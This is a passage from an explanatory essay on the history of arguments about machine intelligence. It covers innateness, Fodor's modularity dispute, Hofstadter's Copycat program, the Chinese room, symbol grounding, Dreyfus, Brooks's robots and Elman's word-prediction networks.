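Both rules work for simple sentences, but they give different results for "The man who is tall is in the room". The first rule gives "Is the man who tall is in the room?", while the second gives the correct "Is the man who is tall in the room?" Chomsky held that children hardly ever hear questions of this kind, yet never adopt the first rule. He concluded that they must already be disposed to consider only rules that depend on sentence structure.

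In 1987 the linguists Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama prompted children aged three to five to ask such questions. The children made mistakes, but not the one the first rule predicts.

Chomsky is right that, as with Marcus's four-digit numbers, the data leave the choice open, so the learner must contribute a preference. His argument is weaker where it assumes that children almost never hear the decisive questions, which the linguists Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz disputed in 2002, and that no other sentences provide indirect evidence. Even if children need a preference for structure, it might be a general tendency to group things into larger units rather than one specific to language. Researchers can now test the claim more directly by training networks on roughly as much language as a child receives.

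The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke made a comparable case for knowledge of the physical and social world, proposing that infants have a few systems of "core knowledge", including ones for objects, number and agents. In an experiment she published with Philip Kellman in 1983, four-month-olds watched a rod move back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. When the block was gone, they looked longer at two short rods than at one long rod, as if the gap surprised them. With Fei Xu, Spelke found that six-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16, but not 8 from 12, which suggests an approximate sense of number. Amanda Woodward repeatedly showed infants a hand reaching for one of two toys. They then looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it took a new path to the same one, apparently because they treated the reach as having a goal.

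Experiments like these support the view that people begin with some useful expectations, but four months is long enough to learn a good deal about objects. When Alan Slater and colleagues tested newborns with the partly hidden rod in 1990, the newborns looked longer at the complete rod, the opposite of what the older infants did. Apparently newborns see only the two visible pieces. But Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara raised newly hatched chicks with a partly hidden triangle and found that they later preferred to approach a whole triangle rather than a fragmented one. So an animal can perceive a partly hidden object as whole with very little visual experience, though human infants seem to need more time.

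### Fodor's objection to massive modularity

A module is a mental system specialised for one kind of problem. Fodor popularised the term with *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), but he meant something narrower than Pinker did. His modules are fast, automatic and, above all, isolated from knowledge held elsewhere in the mind. For example, a line with arrowheads pointing outward looks shorter than an equal line with arrowheads pointing inward, even to someone who has measured both, because the visual system does not use that knowledge. Fodor thought that perception and speech recognition work this way, but not reasoning.

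From the 1990s on, Sperber defended "massive modularity", the view that modules carry out reasoning as well. The philosopher Peter Carruthers later argued for it in his book *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006). Fodor attacked the idea in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), a reply to Pinker's book. He argued that isolated modules cannot judge which explanation of an event is best, because that can depend on anything a person knows, and each module can consult only its own store of information. For example, if someone comes home to a wet kitchen floor, the cause might be a leaking pipe, a thirsty dog, last night's storm or a child's science project, and nobody can list in advance all the facts that might help decide between them.

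Fodor also asked how a problem reaches the right module. A vampire bat can recognise a cheat as a bat that has a full stomach but refuses to share blood. People, however, make bargains about almost anything, so before a cheater detector can work, some other process has to identify cassava root as a benefit and a tattoo as a requirement. That process has to interpret stories about many subjects, so it looks rather like the general intelligence that modules were supposed to replace.

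Pinker (2005), in *So how does the mind work?*, replied that Fodor was describing the achievements of science over millennia, not ordinary common sense. He also said that he had never used "specialisation" to mean isolation. The heart and lungs, for example, do different jobs but constantly depend on each other. *Modularity in cognition* likewise argues that most critics of massive modularity miss its central idea, specialisation of function.

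The reply about isolation is good, but it makes the theory much less definite. If specialised systems can draw freely on one another's information, their existence does not explain how the mind finds the relevant piece. The reply about science is less convincing, because the same problem arises in everyday reasoning, such as working out why a floor is wet. Fodor thought that nobody knew how the mind finds relevant information, and he doubted that the computational theories then available could explain it. He did not conclude that a faster or more general computer would manage it.

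### Specialisation as a result of learning

In *Rethinking Innateness* (1996), Elman, Annette Karmiloff-Smith and four colleagues challenged the inference that specialised mental systems must be innate. They accepted that adult minds contain such systems and that no learner starts from nothing. But they distinguished between different things that genes might fix. Genes might fix detailed representations, such as knowledge of grammar, which in a network would mean setting the weights in advance, or they might fix only the network's general layout or the timing of its growth. They thought that innate representations were rare in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and that experience could produce the specialisation from small differences in layout and timing.

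Some of their evidence came from experiments on newborn ferrets. When researchers rerouted nerve fibres from the ferrets' eyes towards the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, cells there came to respond to visual patterns. Children who suffer damage to the left side of the brain early in life often develop language within the normal range, although similar damage in an adult can severely impair it. The tissue evidently doesn't contain a finished faculty at birth. A nativist can answer that sight and hearing may need similar processing, and that tissue able to do either might still be unable to perform every function.

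Reading is a harder case for anyone who infers that a specialised brain region must be innate. Literate adults have a small region on the left side of the brain that responds strongly to written words, and damage to it can impair reading while leaving speech intact. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so natural selection cannot have produced a faculty for reading. The region must have become specialised through learning, though probably by adapting older machinery for recognising shapes.

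Cosmides and Tooby had allowed for this in their 1992 chapter. They wrote that an adaptation need not be present at birth or develop without experience, and that how a design gets built makes no difference to natural selection as long as it gets built. That makes their theory of human evolution easier to defend, but it weakens much of the argument about machines. If a child's specialised systems may come partly from learning, an engineer might also produce them by training a network. Researchers can examine whether specialised parts form inside trained networks.

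## Hofstadter's argument that intelligence is fluid analogy-making

From 1983, Hofstadter worked on a small-scale version of the problem Fodor raised about how a mind finds relevant facts. He held that thinking consists largely of perceiving one situation as another, and that people can do this because their concepts adapt to the situation.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who worked on these ideas as Hofstadter's doctoral student, gives an everyday example in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (2001). A woman says that her flight from Boston to San Francisco left four hours late and that the airline lost her four bags. "The same thing happened to me," says her friend, thinking of a two-hour delay between Adelaide and Perth and two lost bags out of three. Nearly every detail differs, but both see at once what he means. Mitchell thinks ordinary recognition works this way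 too. People recognise the letter A in hundreds of typefaces, though some have no pointed top and others no crossbar.

Hofstadter calls this bending of concepts "slippage", which means replacing a concept with a related one when moving from one situation to another. Slippage requires some "pressure", meaning a feature of the two situations that makes the replacement fit. A mind would be scatterbrained if its concepts slipped without pressure, but without any slippage it would be as literal as most computer programs.

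This view put him at odds with the rule-based AI of the time. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, had said that everything interesting in cognition happens above 100 milliseconds, about the time it takes to recognise your mother. Hofstadter replied in an essay of the early 1980s that everything interesting happens in less time than that. Before a mind can apply a rule such as "from P and Q, infer P", it must recognise the situation as a case of P and Q, and he thought most of the intelligence lay in that recognition. He expected recognition to emerge from many small unconscious events, much as an ant colony finds a short path to food without any single ant comparing the routes.

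Like Cosmides and Tooby, Hofstadter thought that no mind could check every possibility, however fast it was. Suppose a car won't start. The timing belt may have slipped off or broken, but a neighbour may also have cut it, or, in Mitchell's example, its atoms may have tunnelled into a parallel universe. Nobody can give all of these equal weight, but a program that rules out the neighbour in advance will fail if he did cut it. So every possibility has to be available, but the strange ones should get attention only when there is evidence for them.

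Hofstadter still thought machine intelligence was possible. In Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder's *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter* (2008), he described a person's soul as a pattern that could exist in more than one medium, and supposed that AI would succeed eventually.

### How Copycat works

Hofstadter and Mitchell built a program called Copycat to show what such a mind might be like on a very small scale. It solves letter-string puzzles that Hofstadter (1984) introduced in an MIT memo, *The Copycat Project*. If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? Nearly everyone says ijl. Someone could defend ijd by saying that the last letter turned into a d, but few people find that convincing. Since no answer is provably correct, Hofstadter asks in the memo what makes some of these analogies better than others.

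Hofstadter and Mitchell (1995), in a chapter also called *The Copycat Project*, describe the program's long-term memory as a network of about 60 concepts, including the 26 letters, "successor" (the next letter), "leftmost", "group" and "opposite". Links join related concepts, and the shorter a link, the more easily one concept slips into the other. The lengths change as the program runs. For example, the concept "opposite" labels both the link between left and right and the link between successor and predecessor. If "opposite" becomes active, both links shrink, so a slippage from left to right makes one from successor to predecessor more likely. Each concept also has a fixed "depth", a number for how abstract it is. Deep concepts stay active longer and slip less easily.

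The program's short-term memory, the workspace, starts with just the three strings. Small pieces of code called codelets then build structures on the strings, without a central procedure directing them. They may bond two neighbouring letters, collect bonded letters into a group, or build a bridge between parts of different strings that seem to play the same role. One codelet proposes a bond, another estimates how well it fits with what is already there, and a third builds it.

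The program picks the next codelet to run from a pool, using a lottery weighted by urgency. This lets many weak hints add up. Suppose one codelet of urgency 10 supports one reading of a string, while forty codelets of urgency 1 support another. In the lottery, there is an 80% chance that one of the forty runs first. If the program always ran the most urgent codelet first, a steady supply of urgent codelets could keep the forty from ever running.

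The program's choices are more or less random depending on a number called the temperature. In *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, Mitchell and Hofstadter explain that the temperature is high when the program has built little good structure, and that a higher temperature makes its decisions more random. Suppose one letter group has twice the weight of another when a codelet chooses between them. At a middling temperature, the codelet is twice as likely to choose the heavier group. One way to adjust these odds at other temperatures is to raise the weights to a power that grows as the temperature falls. A power of ½ makes the heavier group only 1.4 times as likely to be chosen, while a power of 3 makes it 8 times as likely.

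Mitchell follows one run on a harder puzzle: if abc changes to abd, what should mrrjjj change to? The temperature starts at 100. After 30 codelets have run, the program has bonded two of the j's, and the temperature is 94. After 96, it has found the alphabetical order in abc, and the temperature is 76. It then keeps making and breaking structures, because mrrjjj has no alphabetical order to match. Eventually the groups rr and jjj create enough pressure for the program to treat the single m as a group of one. By then, codelets have begun to record the lengths of groups, and the lengths 1, 2, 3 form a sequence like abc. The temperature falls to 11, and the program answers mrrjjjj, whose groups have lengths 1, 2, 4.

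In 1,000 runs, Copycat gave the more obvious answer mrrkkk 705 times and mrrjjjj only 42 times. But mrrjjjj was the better answer by the program's own measure, temperature, which is lower for better answers. Its average final temperature was 21, compared with 43 for mrrkkk.

A faster computer would help here, because it could do a hundred runs in the time of one and then compare the temperatures. At a rate of 42 in 1,000, a hundred runs have about a 99% chance of producing mrrjjjj at least once. If the network did not contain the concept of length, however, no number of runs would produce that answer.

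### If abc becomes abd, what does xyz become?

The natural rule is to replace the rightmost letter with its successor, but z has no successor. Most people answer xya, going back to the start of the alphabet. Hofstadter and Mitchell deliberately made that impossible, because they wanted to see how the program would deal with being stuck. Here are three of the answers that remain:

| Answer | Rule applied to xyz | Slippages in the rule |
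|---|---|---|
| xyd | Replace the rightmost letter with d | None |
| yyz | Replace the leftmost letter with its successor | Rightmost to leftmost |
| wyz | Replace the leftmost letter with its predecessor | Rightmost to leftmost, successor to predecessor |

The answer xyd copies the literal result of the first change, the letter d, instead of using a successor. Mitchell finds this more reasonable than answering ijd for ijk, because z has no successor.

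To reach wyz, the program has to see the two strings as mirror images, which takes several steps:

1. The failure to find a successor for z raises the temperature, which makes it easier for existing structures to break up.
2. Codelets may now record that a is the first letter of the alphabet and z the last, and build a bridge between them.
3. That bridge pairs first with last and leftmost with rightmost. Both are pairs of opposites, so "opposite" becomes active and the link between successor and predecessor shrinks.
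4. With a matched to z, the c at the other end of abc matches the x.
5. The rule "replace the rightmost letter with its successor" becomes "replace the leftmost letter with its predecessor", and x becomes w.

The answer yyz comes from making only half of this change. In abc, the last letter moved away from its neighbour, from c to d. The first letter also moves away from its neighbour in wyz, but in yyz it moves towards its neighbour and becomes the same letter. Slippages that fit together preserve more of the original change, which is roughly what the temperature is supposed to measure.

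Mitchell reports that many people consider wyz a real insight, even if they did not think of it themselves, though this is a judgement of taste. How the program reached wyz is more impressive than the answer, because nobody wrote a rule telling it to reverse the string when it reaches the end of the alphabet.

### Who supplied the concepts?

The main criticism of Copycat is that its designers did much of the work themselves. They chose the 60 concepts, decided which ones to link, and set each concept's depth by hand. They gave "opposite" a high depth value because they had noticed that deep concepts kept turning up in the best solutions, so they deserve some of the credit when the program uses "opposite" to reach wyz. Lecture notes in the University of Sussex's *Generative Creativity* similarly point out that the program relies on built-in rules, not on examples. Copycat also begins every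 run in the same state, so it learns nothing from one puzzle that could help with the next.

Hofstadter and Mitchell replied that they had made the domain small so that general problems would stand out. They meant "successor" to stand for any relation between different things, such as "parent of" or "employed by". This is a fair defence of the method, since physicists also begin with frictionless planes. But it does not answer Fodor's point about the wet floor, because Hofstadter and Mitchell could list in advance everything that might matter in Copycat's world.

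In 1992 Hofstadter made a similar complaint about other people's programs. With the philosopher David Chalmers and the computer scientist Robert French, he argued that programs credited with scientific discoveries or clever analogies had received their data in a form that left little to discover. This objection applies less to Copycat, which has to find the groups in mrrjjj itself. But Copycat never has to work out which marks on a page are letters, or that letters are what matters.

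Mitchell acknowledged in 2001 that nobody had yet shown that the approach would work in realistic situations, with a much larger stock of concepts. She was encouraged by two related programs, one that made analogies between objects on a café table and one that designed letters on a grid, but these also worked in small worlds. If a mind needs tens of thousands of concepts with suitable distances between them, setting those distances by hand is not promising, and Copycat does not show how experience could set them instead.

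Hofstadter and Mitchell also argued that neural networks could not produce slippage. They said one concept can slip into another only by jumping from one definite core to another, and a network that spreads each concept over many units has no such cores. As with Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, this leaves open whether training could produce something that works like a core.

### Chess, music and Kurzweil

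Hofstadter's theory also led him to a testable prediction. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that a program that could beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and that it might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. His guess fitted the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's finding that chess masters do not search much further ahead than weaker players, but see the board in meaningful patterns. If chess depends on perception, and perception is the core of intelligence, a champion program should have both perception and intelligence.

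Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, and it could only play chess. After the machine won a game in an earlier match, in February 1996, Hofstadter told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought but now realised that it didn't, just as it is possible to fly without flapping wings.

The comparison is good and leaves his account of how people play chess intact. But it weakens his case against brute speed, because he had predicted that chess would need general intelligence, and it didn't. If he can say afterwards that any task a machine masters did not require thought, his theory no longer predicts what machines will be unable to do. To his credit, he invited opponents to speak at a public meeting that October. According to the Stanford News Service's *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia*, they included Monroe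 Newborn, who argued that programs like Deep Blue do think.

Computer-composed music troubled Hofstadter more. In 1979 he had written that a program able to compose like Chopin or Bach would have to wander through the world on its own and feel what living in it is like. The composer David Cope later wrote Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI, a program with no such experience. It cut a composer's scores into short fragments and recombined them, keeping patterns that recurred across several works and joining the fragments in ways typical of the composer. When Hofstadter had a pianist play a real Chopin mazurka and one by EMI at the Eastman School of Music, many listeners, including faculty members, thought EMI's was the real one. He wrote that perhaps Chopin, or music, or the human soul was shallower than he had believed.

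A less gloomy explanation is that some of the feeling listeners heard in EMI's mazurka may have been Chopin's, since EMI started from music he had written. EMI is therefore not a clear counterexample to the claim that somebody has to have lived to compose like that. It does show that listeners cannot tell from the music alone whether the composer had any feelings. Hofstadter himself distinguished between the product and the process. The Stanford News Service reports that he thought Steve Larson's melody programs were more psychologically realistic than Cope's, but that Cope's produced the most lifelike music.

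By the 2000s Hofstadter was directing his objections at Kurzweil and Moravec. He discussed forecasts like theirs in a 2005 essay, *Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity*, written for a volume in honour of John Holland. Chalmers later listed the essay among the few academic treatments of the singularity, according to Awret's *Introduction* (2012) to a journal issue on the subject. In a 2007 interview with American Scientist, Hofstadter compared the forecasters' ideas to good food blended with dog excrement, because nobody could separate the sound parts from the rest.

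In his interview with Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder, also from 2007, Hofstadter made a more useful objection. Kurzweil expected tiny robots in the bloodstream to record a brain's wiring, which a computer would then run. Hofstadter pointed out that this plan "totally bypasses the need for cognitive science or AI", because nobody would have to understand the mind in order to copy it. He found the prospect repugnant and suspected that fear of death had clouded Kurzweil's judgement. Neither reaction affects whether the plan would work, and neither does his theory of analogy, since an accurate copy of a brain would include whatever makes its concepts fluid. He otherwise disagreed only about timing, expecting the plan to take "Centuries, at least", though he added that he didn't really know. In 2023 he said that the pace of progress had caught him completely off guard, according to the excerpts in *Douglas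 Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*.

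## The argument that meaning needs a body and a world

Hofstadter found Kurzweil's plan to copy a brain onto a computer repugnant but not impossible. The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that even a perfect simulation of a brain's activity would understand nothing, because running a program is never enough for understanding. People often group Searle with the psychologist Stevan Harnad, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who also thought that AI had left something out by treating the mind as a program that handles symbols. But their arguments support different conclusions, and some don't imply that a machine without a body will do any task badly.

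### The Chinese room

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although the story doesn't state this. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts claimed that the program literally understood the story.

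Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined doing such a program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rule book that tells him which shapes to hand back in response to others. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they call what he hands back answers. If the rules are good enough, nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand Chinese either. In his terms, the program has "only a syntax but no semantics" because it sorts symbols by shape, which doesn't give them meaning.

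The man in Searle's Chinese room would not learn any Chinese by working a million times faster. In his 1999 review of Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books, Searle therefore granted every forecast about computing power but called them irrelevant. More power, he wrote, "moves us not one bit closer to creating a conscious machine". Neural networks did not change his argument, because a symbol-manipulating machine, or the man in the room, can carry out any computation that a network can. He argued that simulating a brain does not create a mind, just as simulating a stomach does not digest a pizza.

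The comparison with digestion is where most of the disagreement lies. A simulated stomach digests nothing, but a simulated pocket calculator really does produce correct sums. If understanding is like digestion, Searle is right, and if it is like addition, a good enough simulation of it is the real thing. (Searle would say that the calculator doesn't add either, and that people merely interpret its voltages as numbers.)

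Searle did think that machines could understand, since he regarded the brain as a machine. He argued that understanding depends on the brain's physical power to cause mental states. Some other material might share that power, just as some other chemical might do what chlorophyll does, but he did not say what the power consists of. His argument therefore counts against Fodor and Pinker as much as against Kurzweil, because a language of thought or a set of specialised faculties could also run as a program.

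Searle's critics at Berkeley replied that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the paper he does his calculations on, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, he argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

That answer is weaker than it looks. When asked in English what the story was about, the man has no idea, but when asked in Chinese, he explains about the burned hamburger. He seems to have two bodies of knowledge with little contact between them, and the English speaker's ignorance does not show that nothing else in his head understands. Searle considered this version and said that the Chinese part knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle", which is what he needed to prove.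 His critics, however, had not shown that the system does understand, only that the man's ignorance leaves the question open.

Searle's story also encourages readers to picture a man with a few slips of paper. A language model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one piece of a word. At one operation per second, without stopping, Searle would need more than 6,000 years for each piece. He could fairly say that quantity changes nothing. But his argument relies on it being obvious that the process involves no understanding, and nobody has reliable intuitions about a process like that.

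Another group of critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols come from the camera and others drive the motors. He doesn't know this, and he understands no more than before. He thought that adding a body to a program would not give it understanding, so his argument is not an argument that a mind needs a body, even though it is grouped with them.

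### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad accepted Searle's conclusion about programs that only manipulate symbols, but he thought the right connection to the world could give symbols meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Every unknown word leads to more unknown words. An adult might manage it as a codebreaker would, by drawing on a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thought that nobody could learn a first language this way, and that a purely symbolic model of the mind was in the same position. Such a model lacks grounding, a connection between a symbol and what it refers to that does not run only through other symbols.

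He proposed to build this connection up from the senses:

1. The system keeps internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the eye. By comparing them, it can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are.
2. It learns to filter these copies, keeping only the features that distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and everything else it might confuse with them. The name "horse" attaches to the result.
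3. It combines names into descriptions, such as "zebra" = "horse" and "stripes". Someone who had never seen a zebra could then recognise one at first sight.

Harnad suggested that a neural network could do the learning in the second step. He agreed with Fodor and Pylyshyn that thought needs symbols that combine systematically. He allowed that some of the sensory filters might be innate, but he expected people to learn most of them, since evolution could hardly have provided one for every category people would need.

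A language model is also a neural network, but it still faces Harnad's problem. His network would connect "horse" to horses because it received images of them, while a network trained only on text receives just words. Harnad added in a note that access to all of Chinese literature would help the learner no more than the dictionary did.

The main reply is that meaning consists in relations among concepts. A chess bishop is whatever moves as bishops do, whether it is made of wood or exists only on a screen. Someone understands "uncle" by knowing how uncles are related to parents, brothers and cousins. This is close to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by the material that plays the role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies functionalism as Searle's target. A dictionary gives only a few relations for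 each word, but a library gives a vast number. People blind from birth learn from conversation that orange is more like red than like blue, and it would be odd to say that those words mean nothing to them.

Relations may still fit more than one arrangement of things. A complete table of the distances between a country's towns is enough to draw a map, but the map's mirror image fits the table equally well. But once a traveller has located three towns that are not in a straight line, the table fixes the positions of all the others. If language is at all like this, Harnad is right that a system needs some links to the world, but it may need surprisingly few. His zebra example shows how a word can get its grounding from other words.

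### Dreyfus on skill

Dreyfus objected to AI's account of knowledge. According to Brey (2001), he took up the subject after his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) told him that computers had made the theories he was teaching obsolete. He published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972 and reissued it in 1992, with a long new introduction, as *What Computers Still Can't Do*.

Dreyfus was criticizing the attempt to produce intelligence from facts and rules. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, had hoped that common sense would come from cataloguing about ten million facts. But programs could not follow simple children's stories, and nobody knew how to give them the background knowledge of a four-year-old. Dreyfus thought a longer catalogue would not help because common sense is mostly know-how, like knowing how close to stand to a stranger. That know-how depends on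 a person's interests, feelings and bodily abilities, and he thought it hopeless to spell all of this out as a set of beliefs.

His brother Stuart, a computer specialist, described how people acquire skills. A beginner at chess follows rules about features such as the number of pieces on each side. With experience, players notice weaknesses that depend on the whole position, and later they set goals and focus on what is relevant to them. A master sees within seconds that White must attack on the king's side, and the right move simply occurs to a grandmaster. Dreyfus saw no reason to think that the beginner's rules were still operating unconsciously, and compared that idea to supposing that cyclists who learned with training wheels must now be using invisible ones.

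This is a plausible description of how expertise feels, but people have little insight into what produces their skills. Native speakers do not feel themselves applying rules of grammar, but that hardly proves there are none. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell defended symbolic explanations of intelligent behaviour by pointing out that nobody had another explanation. The Dreyfus brothers first suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations, an idea Dreyfus later admitted was unconvincing. Neural networks were a much better answer, because they can learn suitable responses from examples without anybody stating a rule.

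So half of Dreyfus's argument supports the method that later produced language models. But the failure of hand-written rules does not establish his separate claim that a mind needs a body. A network might learn what matters to people from the enormous amount they have written about it, even without needs of its own. According to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books, Dreyfus also admitted, "a trifle gracelessly", to losing at chess to a program called MacHack. Like Hofstadter, he may have been right about how masters play, but programs could win by other means.

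### Brooks's robots

Moravec blamed slow computers for the slowness of early robots such as the Stanford Cart, but Brooks, who built robots at MIT, blamed the robots' design. He pointed out in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) that these robots relied on the most powerful computers available and were still "excruciatingly" slow. They spent most of their computing time on perception and building a detailed model of their surroundings, and then planned a route through the model.

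Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, proposed to do without the model. "The world is its own best model," he wrote, because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot only has to sense the right things often enough. He built up its behaviour in layers, each of which connects sensing to action. His first robot, Allen, had three:

1. **Avoiding things.** Every sonar echo counts as a push away from whatever caused it, and the push weakens with the square of the distance. An obstacle one metre to the left might push with a strength of 1, and another two metres to the right with a strength of ¼, so the robot moves right. A separate reflex stops it if something is directly ahead.
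2. **Wandering.** About every ten seconds, this layer picks a random direction and adds it to the pushes from obstacles.
3. **Exploring.** This layer looks for a distant place and replaces the random direction with a heading towards it. Obstacles may still push the robot off course, so the layer tracks how far the robot has actually moved and corrects the heading.

Another robot, Herbert, wandered around offices collecting empty drink cans, but no part of it held a plan for doing this. One module lined the robot up with a can. The arm began to move when its sensors registered that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person put a can into the hand, Herbert took that one instead.

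Brooks's robots are good evidence that design can matter more than speed. Tom and Jerry, two toy cars, could chase moving objects without hitting them, using a single 256-gate logic chip that could run at a few hundred cycles per second. But they did much less than the Cart, which had to find its way across a cluttered room, so the comparison does not prove Moravec wrong about harder tasks.

The world is also a poor model of anything that isn't present. Someone planning next month's holiday, for example, can't observe next month in advance. Even Brooks's group needed something like a map for Toto, a robot that returned to places it had visited. Toto set aside a small unit for each landmark and linked the units for neighbouring places. These units were representations, although no central program used them. Toto's success is therefore evidence that a robot can manage without a detailed central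 model, but it doesn't show that a robot can manage without representations.

Brooks and his colleagues also designed the layers by hand, so these robots had much built-in structure. He listed unsolved problems, including how to get more than about a dozen modules to cooperate and how to automate their construction. He expected the approach to reach human intelligence because of the pace of evolution. By his dates, evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to the first fish, and only about 550 million more to get from fish to people. He inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once the rest is in place. But how long evolution took is a poor guide to what engineers will find hard, since computers played good chess long before robots could walk well.

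### Concepts built from bodily experience

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that people understand abstract ideas through physical ones. For example, English speakers say that prices rise, and anyone who has added books to a pile has seen that more books make a higher pile. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed in 1999 that thinking about something partly re-enacts the experience of perceiving it.

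In an experiment that Barsalou published with Diane Pecher and René Zeelenberg in 2003, people took slightly longer to confirm that a blender is loud if they had just judged a taste rather than another sound. One would expect this delay if they had to switch from imagining a taste to imagining a sound. But Max Louwerse and Louise Connell later found that statistics of how words occur together could also predict such delays. So the experiment does not show that someone must have heard a blender to know that blenders are loud.

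### Predictions about a system trained only on text

Searle, Harnad, Dreyfus and Brooks were writing about earlier kinds of program. Applied to a network that has learned only from text, their views have these consequences:

| Argument | What the system lacks | What to expect of it | Can performance test this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | The brain's causal powers | No understanding, even if it behaves perfectly | No |
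| Harnad | Links between words and things | No meaning of its own, and perhaps poor performance in robotics and vision | Only the part about performance |
| Dreyfus | A body, needs and practical skills | Poor judgement of what matters in everyday situations | Yes |
| Brooks | Perception and action | Poor performance outside narrow tasks | Yes |
| Barsalou | Traces of sensory experience | Poor performance where meaning depends on the senses or movement | Yes |

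Searle's argument therefore doesn't help predict what computers will be able to do. A program could replace every translator without understanding a word, in Searle's sense of understanding. The argument does matter to Kurzweil's hope of surviving as software, because a copy that neither understood nor felt anything would hardly count as survival.

Harnad made a similar concession. He wrote that grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind, and that AI researchers have no reason to require it if ungrounded symbols work. But he suspected that they would not always work. His example was a program that could describe a scene sensibly and then reveal that it lacked the information that a telephone still exists after the caller has left the room. Alan Turing's test requires a machine to converse like a person. Harnad proposed a stricter version, in which the machine must also recognise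 and handle objects as well as people do. He thought that a machine that passed would be grounded, though Searle would still ask whether it was running a program.

Brooks made the boldest testable claim, that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world, and he dismissed typed input and output as of no interest. He could cite Turing, who wrote in 1948 that learning languages seemed to depend too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible. The fluency of language models is strong evidence against that view of language, but much weaker evidence about the narrower predictions. Those need tests of things people seldom put into words, such as how to turn a sofa to get it round a bend in the stairs.

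## The reply that learning can supply the structure

Rumelhart, McClelland and their colleague Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist, agreed with their critics that thinking needs organised representations, but argued that a network could acquire much of that organisation by adjusting its weights, without evolution or an engineer building it in. They did not claim that a fast computer would become intelligent by itself.

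### Rules that nobody wrote down

Marcus's copying network behaved as if it followed the rule "copy the first three digits and then write 0", but it contained no explicit statement of that rule. Rumelhart and McClelland compared such regularities to the shape of a honeycomb, which comes from lumps of wax pressing against each other, without any plan of a hexagon. Their best-known example was a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs.

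Hinton showed in 1986 that a network could also learn useful categories. He trained it on facts about two families, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", it had to name the right people. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about nationality or generation. But each person's input had to pass through a layer of only six units, and after training, one of these units distinguished the English from the Italians and another responded to a person's generation. Hinton had held back four of the 104 facts from training. The network got all four right in one run and three in another, though four facts are a very small test.

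### Elman's word-prediction networks

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, asked whether a network could learn anything about grammar just by predicting the next word. His network, the type that Marcus later tested on "a rose is a rose", has a simple form of memory:

1. The input units receive the current word.
2. The hidden units combine that word with a copy of their own activity from the previous step.
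3. The output units produce a prediction of the next word.
4. Backpropagation compares the prediction with the word that actually comes next and adjusts the weights.

A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words. Elman joined the sentences without breaks and trained the network on the whole sequence six times. Each word switched on a different input unit, so the input for "man" was no more similar to the input for "woman" than to that for "eat".

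Nobody could predict these sentences perfectly, since "woman eat" might continue with "cookie" or "bread". Elman therefore compared the network's outputs with how often each word actually came next. The average score was 0.92, where 1 means the proportions match perfectly.

He then recorded the activity of the 150 hidden units each time a word appeared, averaged the patterns for each word, and grouped the words with the most similar averages. Nouns and verbs formed separate groups. Within the nouns, living things separated from inanimate objects, and people from animals. Verbs separated according to whether they needed a direct object. The groups probably formed because the network had to make similar predictions after words like "man" and "woman", so training gave those words similar hidden patterns.

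Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that averaging could produce such groups even without learning, because the hidden units also respond to the preceding words, and nouns tend to follow similar words. Elman then grouped all the individual patterns, more than 27,000 of them, and reported the same arrangement, with no occurrence of a word in another word's branch. Repeating the analysis on an untrained network would have tested Plate's point more directly.

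In another test, Elman replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", and did no further training. The pattern for "zog" took the place of "man" in the groupings. This looks like a child guessing what sort of thing a new word refers to. But Elman had left two input units spare, and if "zog" used one of them, the weights from that unit had never changed in training. The grouping would then depend entirely on the words before "zog". The matching output unit would always have had a target of 0, so the network would hardly ever predict "zog", however well the word fitted, which is the same problem Marcus raised with "a blicket is a".

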